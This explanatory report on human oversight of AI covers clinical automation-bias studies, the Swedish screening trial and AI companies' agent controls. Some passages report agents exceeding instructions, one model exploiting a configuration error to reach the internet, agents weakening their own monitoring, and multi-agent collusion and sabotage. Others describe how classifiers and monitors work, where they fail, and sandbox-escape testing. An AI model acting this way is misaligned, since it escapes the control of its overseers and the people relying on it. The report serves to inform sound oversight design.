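*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI from Population Statistics to Individual Care* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, half with a language model and half with conventional resources only. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access to it gained little of its advantage.

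*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) ties synergy to people correcting the AI's errors and the AI correcting theirs. Its tests on seven clinical datasets confirmed that synergy is not guaranteed and revealed a "dominance trap" when the AI performed very well. The paper recommends improving the interaction, and making people's errors and the AI's less alike, before trying to make the model more accurate.

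### The dispute over feedback

Some of the pessimism may come from how researchers run their experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Participants therefore had little chance to learn which cases the AI handled reliably.

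Only ten of the 74 experiments included any feedback on outcomes. Results were better in those ten (*g* = 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), although neither figure differed reliably from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain in experiments that included feedback (*g* = 0.30) and a clear loss in those that did not (*g* = −0.31).

This makes sense, because an explanation can sound convincing even when it is wrong, and people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. But only 24 results involved both explanations and feedback, and the true gain could still be zero. No experiment had randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Berger and colleagues present the pattern as a reason to run such experiments.

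Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning. A radiologist who clears a scan may hear about a missed bleed days later, or never if the patient goes to another hospital. The monthly review of confirmed misses would help, but radiologists would learn much more slowly from it than from feedback after every scan.

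### When the advice is wrong

Some experimenters plant errors in the AI's output because results averaged over good and bad advice don't show how people cope with the bad advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 gave the wrong category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks.

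| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. Part of the drop in accuracy came from losing good advice, so the full drop overstates the harm of bad advice. The system was also simulated, and its suggestions were wrong three times in ten, which is a high rate.

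*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study that compared the accuracy of 223 health professionals given AI advice with their own baseline without it. Correct advice made accurate decisions far more likely, but wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. The review also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check. Both findings apply to an emergency doctor who acts on the CT tool's flag before the radiologist reports, because the doctor is not a specialist in reading scans and cannot easily check the flag.

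Language models pose the same risk when they give open-ended advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases and the Impact of Their Diagnostic Outputs on Physicians*, a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased output sharply reduced the gains, and asking the model for further reasoning did not fix the problem.

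### Training, explanations and warnings

Training is the obvious remedy, and Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether trained physicians could still make mistakes. The randomised trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group's suggestions were free of errors, but the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes into the other group's.

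About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The group with faulty advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the course did not fully protect them from being misled. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT.

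A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings. Seventy-two physicians with AI training received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with errors planted in the advice for three. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each piece of advice. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

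The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. This is encouraging, because the warnings cost little and left the decision to the physician. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them worked. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If all the models miss the same error, the light may be green when the physician needs a warning.

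The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations had no significant effect on synergy, but in 2026 they found that explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong answer. Berger and colleagues' results may explain the inconsistency, since most participants never learned which explanations had been misleading.

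For the CT tool, a warning on scans from patients with recent surgery seems more worthwhile than a longer explanation of every flag. The radiologist can use the warning to see which scans need a closer look, and the hospital can test it on old scans before anyone relies on it.

### Why people miss rare errors

Researchers deliberately plant errors more often than a good tool would make them. The signal detection model explains why people tend to miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer, even without fatigue.

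Suppose an overseer is moderately good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, with a *d′* of 2, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible overall. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the best threshold is:

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] ÷ *d′*

When half of the outputs are wrong, *c* is 0. When one in ten is wrong, *c* is ln(9) ÷ 2, or 1.10, so the overseer needs much stronger evidence before questioning an output. The table shows the consequences.

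| Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Right outputs questioned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 46% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | Less than 0.1% |

The overseer's ability is the same in every row. When only one output in 100 is wrong, most odd-looking outputs are correct, so an overseer who wants to be right as often as possible should usually let them pass.

A hospital would want a lower threshold, because a missed bleed is far worse than an unnecessary second look. If it counted a missed error as 99 times worse, the overseer would again catch 84% of the errors. In 1,000 outputs with ten errors, the overseer would catch about eight of them but also question about 157 correct outputs. A night radiologist who takes ten calls an hour is unlikely to keep questioning that many correct outputs for long.

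Real overseers may also look less carefully when they expect the machine to be right, which would lower *d′* itself. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters received AI help of varying quality. Those with the better AI evaluated résumés less carefully and did worse than those with a deliberately imperfect AI. The experiment varied the AI's quality, so it is indirect evidence about the effect of rare errors, but it fits Bainbridge's earlier point that people can't keep watching closely for something that hardly ever happens.

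When errors are rare, people also get little practice at spotting them. A radiologist who sees one clear tool error a month has little chance to learn what such errors look like. The hospital could train radiologists on old scans that the tool is known to have misread and give the answer after each one, but a session full of errors may not prepare them to catch errors that come up only once a month.

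### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks findings like these undermine many existing rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assume that people can do this, but Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't.

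On this view, a policy that relies on ineffective oversight can be worse than useless. It legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. It also lets the vendor and the agency blame the overseer when something goes wrong, although the overseer had only formal control and little chance of catching the error.

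A manager at the hospital might dismiss worries about faint bleeds by saying that a radiologist reads every scan, and the vendor might say the same after a death. Neither would have to show that radiologists who work with the tool catch the bleeds it misses.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and support any proposed human oversight with empirical evidence. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the system. A hospital version could require the vendor and the hospital to publish a test with ordinary night staff before the tool went live. If the staff rejected only a quarter of the tool's harmful advice, as in the invented test, the hospital couldn't count them as the main safeguard.

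Researchers who design oversight reply that poor design causes much of the failure. Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight "can fail easily" and can even introduce new errors and biases, but they still regard it as a critical safeguard if organisations design it well. An experiment that shows each participant 30 cases once, without feedback or support, tests a poor form of oversight. The trial of warnings suggests that a modest change in design can improve results.

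This is a good answer to the claim that oversight can never work, but a weaker defence of policies that require oversight without requiring anyone to test it. An organisation can't tell from a diagram of roles whether its own design is good. Gaube and colleagues also cite Green for the possibility that people can't provide oversight in some settings, but don't say what should happen then.

The two positions overlap, because someone who believes that careful design makes oversight effective should be willing to demonstrate it before launch, which is most of what Green asks for. They disagree more about what to do until that evidence exists. Waiting has a downside when a tool already helps people do better than they would alone, as AI did on average in both meta-analyses. That downside is easier to estimate for a scan than for many of the government decisions Green had in mind. A later scan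 or an operation can confirm a bleed, but a court that detains someone because of a risk score can't find out what the person would have done if released.

### A planned division of reading in Sweden

The MASAI breast screening trial in Sweden tested a different approach, in which the designers decided in advance where people should focus their attention. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022.

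*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, compares two screening groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it.

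| Risk score | Approximate share of examinations | Radiologists | Additional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 70% | One | None beyond the score |
| 8–9 | 20% | One | Marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | 10% | Two | Marks on suspicious areas |
| Highest 1%, within score 10 | 1% | Two | Marks, and an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they read the images before turning on the marks, so they could form their own view of where a tumour might be. They could also refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone. When the software failed to analyse 342 examinations, the women received standard screening, so the designers had planned for the gap that caused trouble in the Thai clinics.

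Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported 338 cancers in the group screened with AI and 262 in the group screened without it, with no significant increase in false alarms. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) mainly compared how many cancers surfaced after a clear screening result, within two years or before the next round. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set the limit at 20% higher, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, but not that it was better on this measure.

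Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly got the all-clear, was 98.5% in both groups.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but judging by the rates, only about 11 fewer cancers surfaced later. Later screening would probably have found many of the extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. However, Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, the kind screening is meant to catch early.

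This trial is much stronger evidence than a laboratory session with planted errors, because it involved real patients, working radiologists and two years of follow-up. But it tested a whole workflow, so it can't show how much each part contributed. The AI group differed from the other in how many people read each image, what they knew beforehand, when they saw the marks and what they were told to do with the highest scores. The recall instruction, for example, could have raised detection by making radiologists defer to the AI more rather than catch its errors.

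The published results also didn't measure how often radiologists overruled a wrong score. If a woman with cancer received a score of 3, one radiologist had to find the tumour without a second reader or any marks from the AI. The cancers that surfaced later include those missed this way, so their low rate is reassuring about the system as a whole. But the rate doesn't show whether radiologists caught the AI's mistakes or the AI seldom made them.

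The ScreenTrustCAD trial divided the work differently. The AI acted as an independent reader and the radiologists didn't see its results, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. Automation bias therefore couldn't affect their first judgement. A high enough AI score could send an examination to a joint meeting even when no radiologist had selected it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists, and that AI alone was also non-inferior. It advises against pooling this trial with the Swedish one because the two were designed to answer different questions.

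The fictional hospital can't copy the Swedish workflow at night because it has only one radiologist then, so there is no second reading to save. It could still hide the tool's marks until the radiologist has looked at the scan. By day, when more radiologists are working, it could send a second reader the scans on which the tool and the first radiologist disagree, since one of them must be wrong. This would not catch a bleed that both had missed.

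## How do AI companies organise oversight of agents?

The CT tool produces one result per scan, and the radiologist can ignore it. Most commercial AI products used to be just as limited. They suggested a film, a route or the next word in a message, which the user could accept or ignore. The large technology companies wrote their first design guidance for products like these.

In 2019 Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. They collected more than 150 recommendations from research and industry and reduced them to 18 guidelines, grouped by when they apply. For example, when someone first uses a product, it should make clear what it can do and how well. When it gets something wrong, the user should be able to dismiss or correct the mistake easily.

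The team refined the guidelines in several rounds. In one, 49 design practitioners looked for places where 20 popular AI products followed or broke the guidelines. This exercise showed that designers could understand the guidelines and apply them to many kinds of product. It did not test whether people make fewer mistakes with a product that follows them.

Google's People + AI Research team published its *People + AI Guidebook* in the same year. It starts with what users need and whether AI is a good way to provide it, then covers users' expectations, explanations, feedback and failures. Both documents discuss context of use and teaming at length. Oversight in them mostly means one user correcting one output, which was reasonable when a product did one thing at a time.

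### Too many requests to read

An *agent* uses software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little prompting. Suppose the hospital buys one to arrange follow-up scans. For each patient, it reads the radiologist's report, decides whether a repeat scan is due, books a slot, writes to the patient and updates the record. If a clerk had to approve every step for 60 patients a day, they would get 300 requests, and nearly all of them would be fine.

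Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally worked this way by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as *approval fatigue*, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of requests according to that article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

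A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are safe. To test how people respond to a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request was altered to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

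The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. They were also working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than a programmer with real files at risk, so the true catch rate may be higher. Fatigue probably explains much of the fall in the catch rate during a session, but some of it may arise because testers who rush get through more requests.

People seem to review an agent's larger requests more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Users may reject many of these plans because of their preferences rather than any danger, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans.

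Reviewing the finished work instead can also create a backlog. If a firm's programmers use AI to submit twice as many pull requests (proposed code changes), and the firm later reverts the same share of them as before, it will revert twice as many.

The steady share of reverted changes would be good news for the firm, because a collapse in quality would probably have raised it. But with twice as many changes, the same share means twice as many reverts. Reverts also include only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so an undiscovered security hole would not count.

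### Anthropic's automatic check

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, from August 2025, describes a "central tension" between agents' autonomy and human oversight. The framework's five principles, which Anthropic listed in a follow-up in April 2026, cover human control, alignment with people's values, the security of agents' interactions, transparency and privacy.

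In practice, people controlled agents mostly through permissions. Claude Code could only read files by default and had to ask before changing any code, according to C# Corner's *Framework to build safe and trustworthy AI agents*. In Claude's apps, users could set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", as Anthropic explained in the same follow-up.

A year after the framework appeared, its example of human control was out of date. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

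The check works in steps, which Anthropic describes in detail:

- Actions that can't do much damage go ahead unchecked. These include reading files and editing them inside the project folder, where the programmer can review the changes later.
- A *classifier*, a separate AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, judges everything else before it runs. A quick filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged.
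- If the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent could not use them to lead the classifier to a bad decision.

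In tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the record of earlier changes.

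The classifier also judged the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. The table reconstructs the full comparison from the published figures.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | **143** | **910** | **1,053** |

The classifier caught 89% of the commands. If either the classifier or the tester could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the automatic check would have caught only six more commands out of more than a thousand, and it would have interrupted everybody all day.

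Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. It also reports that, among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

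The experiment compares the classifier with typical reviewers, not careful ones. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What users do as they gain experience

Before the default changed, many users had already moved away from approving every action. Blockchain News reports that, in a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code proceed without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

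People may be learning to supervise differently, by watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. The Decoder, however, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The share of turns interrupted nearly doubles, from 5% to 9%, but more than nine in ten turns still run without an interruption. Turns without pauses for approval may also contain more actions, so interruptions per action could have fallen.

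Part of the trend may have more ordinary explanations. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text, notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have changed the settings to suit their preferences as they got to know the product. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those for whom the agent has worked well. Judging how well users supervised the agent would require checking whether they interrupted it at the right moments.

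### Watching the whole run

Checking an agent's actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from the actions combined. For example, a hospital's agent might be allowed to read a patient's record, look up a contact number and send a message, but by doing all three it could tell a relative about a diagnosis the patient wanted to keep private.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff had been using, which was designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI paused access because the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had not revealed.

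Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also built a monitor that follows the whole run. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user if it detects signs that the model is getting round a restriction. The user then reviews what happened and decides whether the work should continue.

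OpenAI then replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Frequent pauses in harmless work would bring back the fatigue that the monitor is meant to prevent.

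Stopping an agent can't always undo the effects of what it has already done. In one of the incidents, OpenAI had told the model to post some research results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service. The model instead submitted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, following the public benchmark's instructions for entrants. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

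Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so a company also needs an independent way to confirm that its monitors are still working.

### A thousand agents and no human supervisor

A person can, at least in principle, follow one agent's run. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without anyone directing them. In an earlier version of the project, a researcher had directed dozens of agents.

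In a team of 1,000 agents, one led and the others helped. They claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. Each worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline.

Having a person approve every command would have been impractical. If each agent had run only one command a minute, the team would have produced about 1.7 million commands, and approving them at ten seconds each would have taken one person more than two years of full-time work.

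Martin calls this a "toy experiment", and the task suited unsupervised agents unusually well. A computer can check every step of such a proof, so nobody had to trust the agents to get it right. The sealed environment also limited the harm they could do. The hospital's booking agent has neither advantage, because it must contact real patients and no program can confirm that it has interpreted every report correctly.

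Agents that interact can also cause problems that no single agent would. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. It points out that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

### OpenAI's reviews before each new stage

People can still decide which models get to act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers three stages in a model's life: research, use by employees and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

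During research, models train in isolated environments without live internet access. OpenAI tests this isolation by having teams of its own models try to escape. Monitors track everything its most capable research models do, and if a model reaches the internet, the system automatically pauses the work and alerts security staff.

Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Testing both is a good rule, since the next stage depends on both. Employees then use the model with access to the internet and company systems. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests and examines the alerts from employees' use of the model, and outside parties test its most capable models.

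OpenAI can also stop research models centrally. Its *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system fails, which is consistent with Bainbridge's advice that machines should fail obviously.

These controls have caused some delays, which suggests that they are more than a formality. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after monitors found that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. EconoTimes also reports that the company delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards was taking longer.

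However, OpenAI reviews its own models and has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its standard of proof is also unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a major training run. It describes full *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation, as an "aspirational north star".

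### Context of use gets the least attention

The table maps the companies' main practices onto the three parts of the SEI framework. It leaves out their separate frameworks for dangerous capabilities.

| Practice | Context of use | Teaming | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's automatic check | Customers can list the services and storage they trust | The agent looks for another route after a block, and turns to the user after repeated blocks | A classifier judges riskier actions before they run |
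| OpenAI's monitor for long runs | New tests come from failures in staff use | The user can inspect the run | The monitor pauses the run, and the user decides whether it continues |
| Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents | One task in a sealed environment | Agents coordinate with each other, with no person steering | Automatic checks before and after each action |
| OpenAI's staged reviews | Alerts from staff use inform the release decision | Very little | A review before each stage, and a central way to halt research models |

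AI companies have developed oversight further than context of use or human-machine teaming. They give teaming some attention, mostly as a division of labour. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a shared workspace where people set the strategy and Claude carries it out. This is a sensible starting point, but Dekker and Woods would object that handing over the execution changes the rest of the job. People who no longer do the work may gradually get worse at setting strategy for it.

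Of the three themes, context of use is the one that the companies' practices address least. The companies hold a great deal of data on what users click, but none of the practices in the table requires anyone to observe users at work. Claude Code's check comes closest. By default, it treats only the code project that the user has open as trusted, but a customer can also describe which systems belong to the organisation. That description lists where data may go and does not cover users' working conditions, such as whether a clerk is covering two desks.

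This gap is partly unavoidable, since Anthropic can't visit every office that installs its agent. The organisation deploying it has to study its own setting, as Penda did in Nairobi. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when a team starts from documents instead. The researchers analysed interviews with eight AI experts and the diaries of two engineers who built a customer-support chatbot for a software company.

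The chatbot's first version drew its answers from the product manuals, which often differed from how support staff solved problems. The team rebuilt it around procedures that people had written for the purpose. Support staff also got a web page where they could update topics and record questions the chatbot couldn't answer.

The study groups its findings into four themes: governance and human authority, repeated refinement with people involved, the constraints of running a system over its lifetime, and collaboration between people and AI. The most useful finding for oversight is that the right to decide shifted with people's expertise and their confidence in the output, often beyond their formal roles. At the hospital, the clerk who understands the booking agent best may end up deciding when to overrule it, even if the written plan gives that power to a manager.

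This was a small study of a chatbot rather than an agent. The engineers were writing about their own project, and the researchers recruited the experts through their own networks. The study gives a good account of how such work can go, but it can't show how common these patterns are.

### Giving an agent more freedom in stages

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026), from Stanford University and the company Inquiryon, offers a plan for organisations that deploy agents. Its pillars are transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. Transparency means keeping a full record of what the agent did, and accountability means that each decision can be traced to a person or an agent. Trustworthiness here means controls on what people delegate, such as approval thresholds and rules for referring a case to a person.

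An agent gains independence in four stages. An *assisted* agent only makes recommendations. A *collaborative* agent plans and works with people. An agent with *supervised autonomy* does limited tasks by itself while people review them, and one with *governed autonomy* works more freely within set policies. The hospital's agent might begin by suggesting appointments to the clerk and later book routine ones itself.

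Cheng and colleagues want agents to move up on the basis of demonstrated reliability. This is a better criterion than a vendor's assurance, but it takes a lot of evidence when errors are rare. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one booking out of 1,000 would still have an 82% chance of completing 200 bookings without one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 bookings in a row without a serious mistake, or 50 days at 60 a day. It could have to restart the count if the underlying model is updated.

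The paper illustrates the plan with an agent that answers customers' emails, and states that this example is not an empirical evaluation. No one has tested whether agents promoted in this way cause less harm.

### Approve each action, or watch and interrupt?

The best argument for having a person approve each action is that refusing a bad command prevents the harm, while interrupting the agent later may only limit it. Control Room's 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, and the agent may have been going wrong for some time before that. An interruption that takes 35 seconds is fast enough to stop a long training run, but too slow to stop a message to the wrong patient, which takes less than a second to send.

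Approval also makes responsibility look clearer than it is, because the log has a name beside every action. A clerk who approves 300 requests a day has formal control but little chance of spotting a bad one, which is the situation Green warned about.

Monitoring with the power to interrupt suits long tasks better, because whoever is watching can judge where the whole sequence of actions is heading. But people are poor at watching something that rarely goes wrong, so software does most of the monitoring and alerts a person when it detects a problem. That person must then quickly work out what the agent has been doing, perhaps for hours. Good summaries of the run would help, provided that someone checks them against the commands the agent ran.

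On balance, the evidence favours automatic checks on routine actions, a monitor for the whole run, and human approval for plans and irreversible steps. Besides being rarer, approval requests have to look different from routine ones and explain what is at stake, because the paid testers caught only about one dangerous command in six even early in a session, before many requests had piled up.

For the follow-up scans, the clerk could approve one list each morning, with the unusual cases at the top and the reason for each booking beside it. The agent could then make the routine bookings itself, but it would need separate permission to cancel an existing appointment. The agent could hold letters for an hour before sending them, so that someone could still stop them. Once a week, the hospital could add a fictitious patient with an obviously wrong booking to the list and record whether the clerk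 notices.

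## How do these frameworks compare with other ways of governing AI?

A fictitious booking each week can test whether the clerk is paying attention, but not whether an outsider could steal the patient records that the agent reads or whether managers would act if the clerk kept missing errors. Other kinds of framework cover such problems more fully, and the hospital and its vendors may need several of them at once.

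The people-centred methods start from one system and the people around it, while management standards start from an organisation. The frontier laboratories' safety frameworks start from a general-purpose model, often before anyone has decided what to use it for.

### NIST's 72 outcomes

NIST released its risk framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) is for organisations of any size, in any sector. The central part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions:

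- **Govern:** the organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities and trains its staff.
- **Map:** it describes what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect, then makes a first decision on whether to go ahead.
- **Measure:** it tests the system and tracks the risks.
- **Manage:** it decides which risks to deal with first and prepares for failures.

The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, nearly all written as outcomes that leave the method open. Under Map 3.5, for example, processes for human oversight are "defined, assessed, and documented". One hospital could meet it with a monthly drill in which night staff suspend the CT tool, and another with a two-page policy that none of the night staff have read. NIST adds that its actions are not a checklist and are not necessarily in order, and that organisations may choose among the categories.

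A companion playbook suggests how to reach the outcomes, and its advice on context is close to that of the people-centred methods. In NIST's *Map*, teams describe the expected users, social norms and operating environment, consult human-factors experts and consider solutions without AI. They also review "off-label" uses, which fall outside the system's approved purpose. If mapping the risks proves too difficult, they may decide not to proceed. The hospital would therefore have a reason not to use the CT tool at the outside company that reads scans after midnight if that company won't let anyone observe its readers.

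NIST gives teaming much less attention. It asks organisations to define roles in "human-AI configurations" and to establish whether a system will support or replace human decisions, but the core has no equivalent of MITRE's interviews or an interdependence table. A hospital could learn from the core that the radiologist needs a defined role, but it would need another method to decide what the radiologist's screen should show.

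The Measure function is more helpful. Under it, tests with people should involve participants who represent the relevant population, and performance should hold up in conditions similar to real use. Both are reasons to test the CT tool with ordinary night staff. But neither requires the hospital to compare how the radiologist performs using the tool with how the tool performs alone, so the hospital could still miss negative synergy.

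NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the framework's web page. It added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

That instruction could have an unintended effect on human oversight. Govern 3.2, under which organisations define who oversees an AI system, belongs to a category about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. If NIST deletes the category, it will have to move the oversight outcome elsewhere in the framework. The 2023 version remains available until the revision appears.

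### A management system that auditors can certify

ISO/IEC 42001 governs how an organisation runs all its AI work. NIST has matched its own outcomes to the clauses of the standard's final draft, which broadly shows what the standard covers. The main clauses cover leadership, planning, resources, staff competence, risk assessment, internal audit, management review and continual improvement. A set of controls addresses more specific subjects, such as data quality, suppliers and information for users.

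This helps a vendor with 30 AI products because the vendor needs only one procedure for approving new products and one for reporting incidents, and senior managers have to review the results.

The word "context" in the standard can be misleading. NIST matches the clause on "the organization and its context" with outcomes about mission and business value, and it matches the clauses on impact assessment with the outcome about a system's users and settings. A vendor could therefore describe its customers, competitors and regulators thoroughly under the first clause without learning that the night radiologist takes ten calls an hour.

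Oversight is similarly spread across several controls. NIST matches Map 3.5 with three, covering responsible design processes, technical documentation and information for users. None has "oversight" in its title, although the guidance beneath a title can be more specific. A vendor preparing for an audit would probably concentrate on having the right documents, but these help the hospital only if they contain facts it can act on, such as which scans the tool can't analyse.

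### The EU expert group's seven requirements

The seven requirements in the guidelines from the European Commission's expert group, published in 2019, are:

1. Human control and oversight
2. A system that is technically robust and safe
3. Protection of privacy and sound management of data
4. Openness about how the system works
5. Fair treatment of a diverse public, without discrimination
6. Benefit to society and the environment
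7. Clear responsibility for the results

A team that applied the group's assessment list to the CT tool might have to consider whether detection is worse in one group of patients, whether the vendor keeps copies of the scans, and who would compensate a patient after an error. A study of the night shift could easily miss all of these, because the radiologist can't see them while reading scans.

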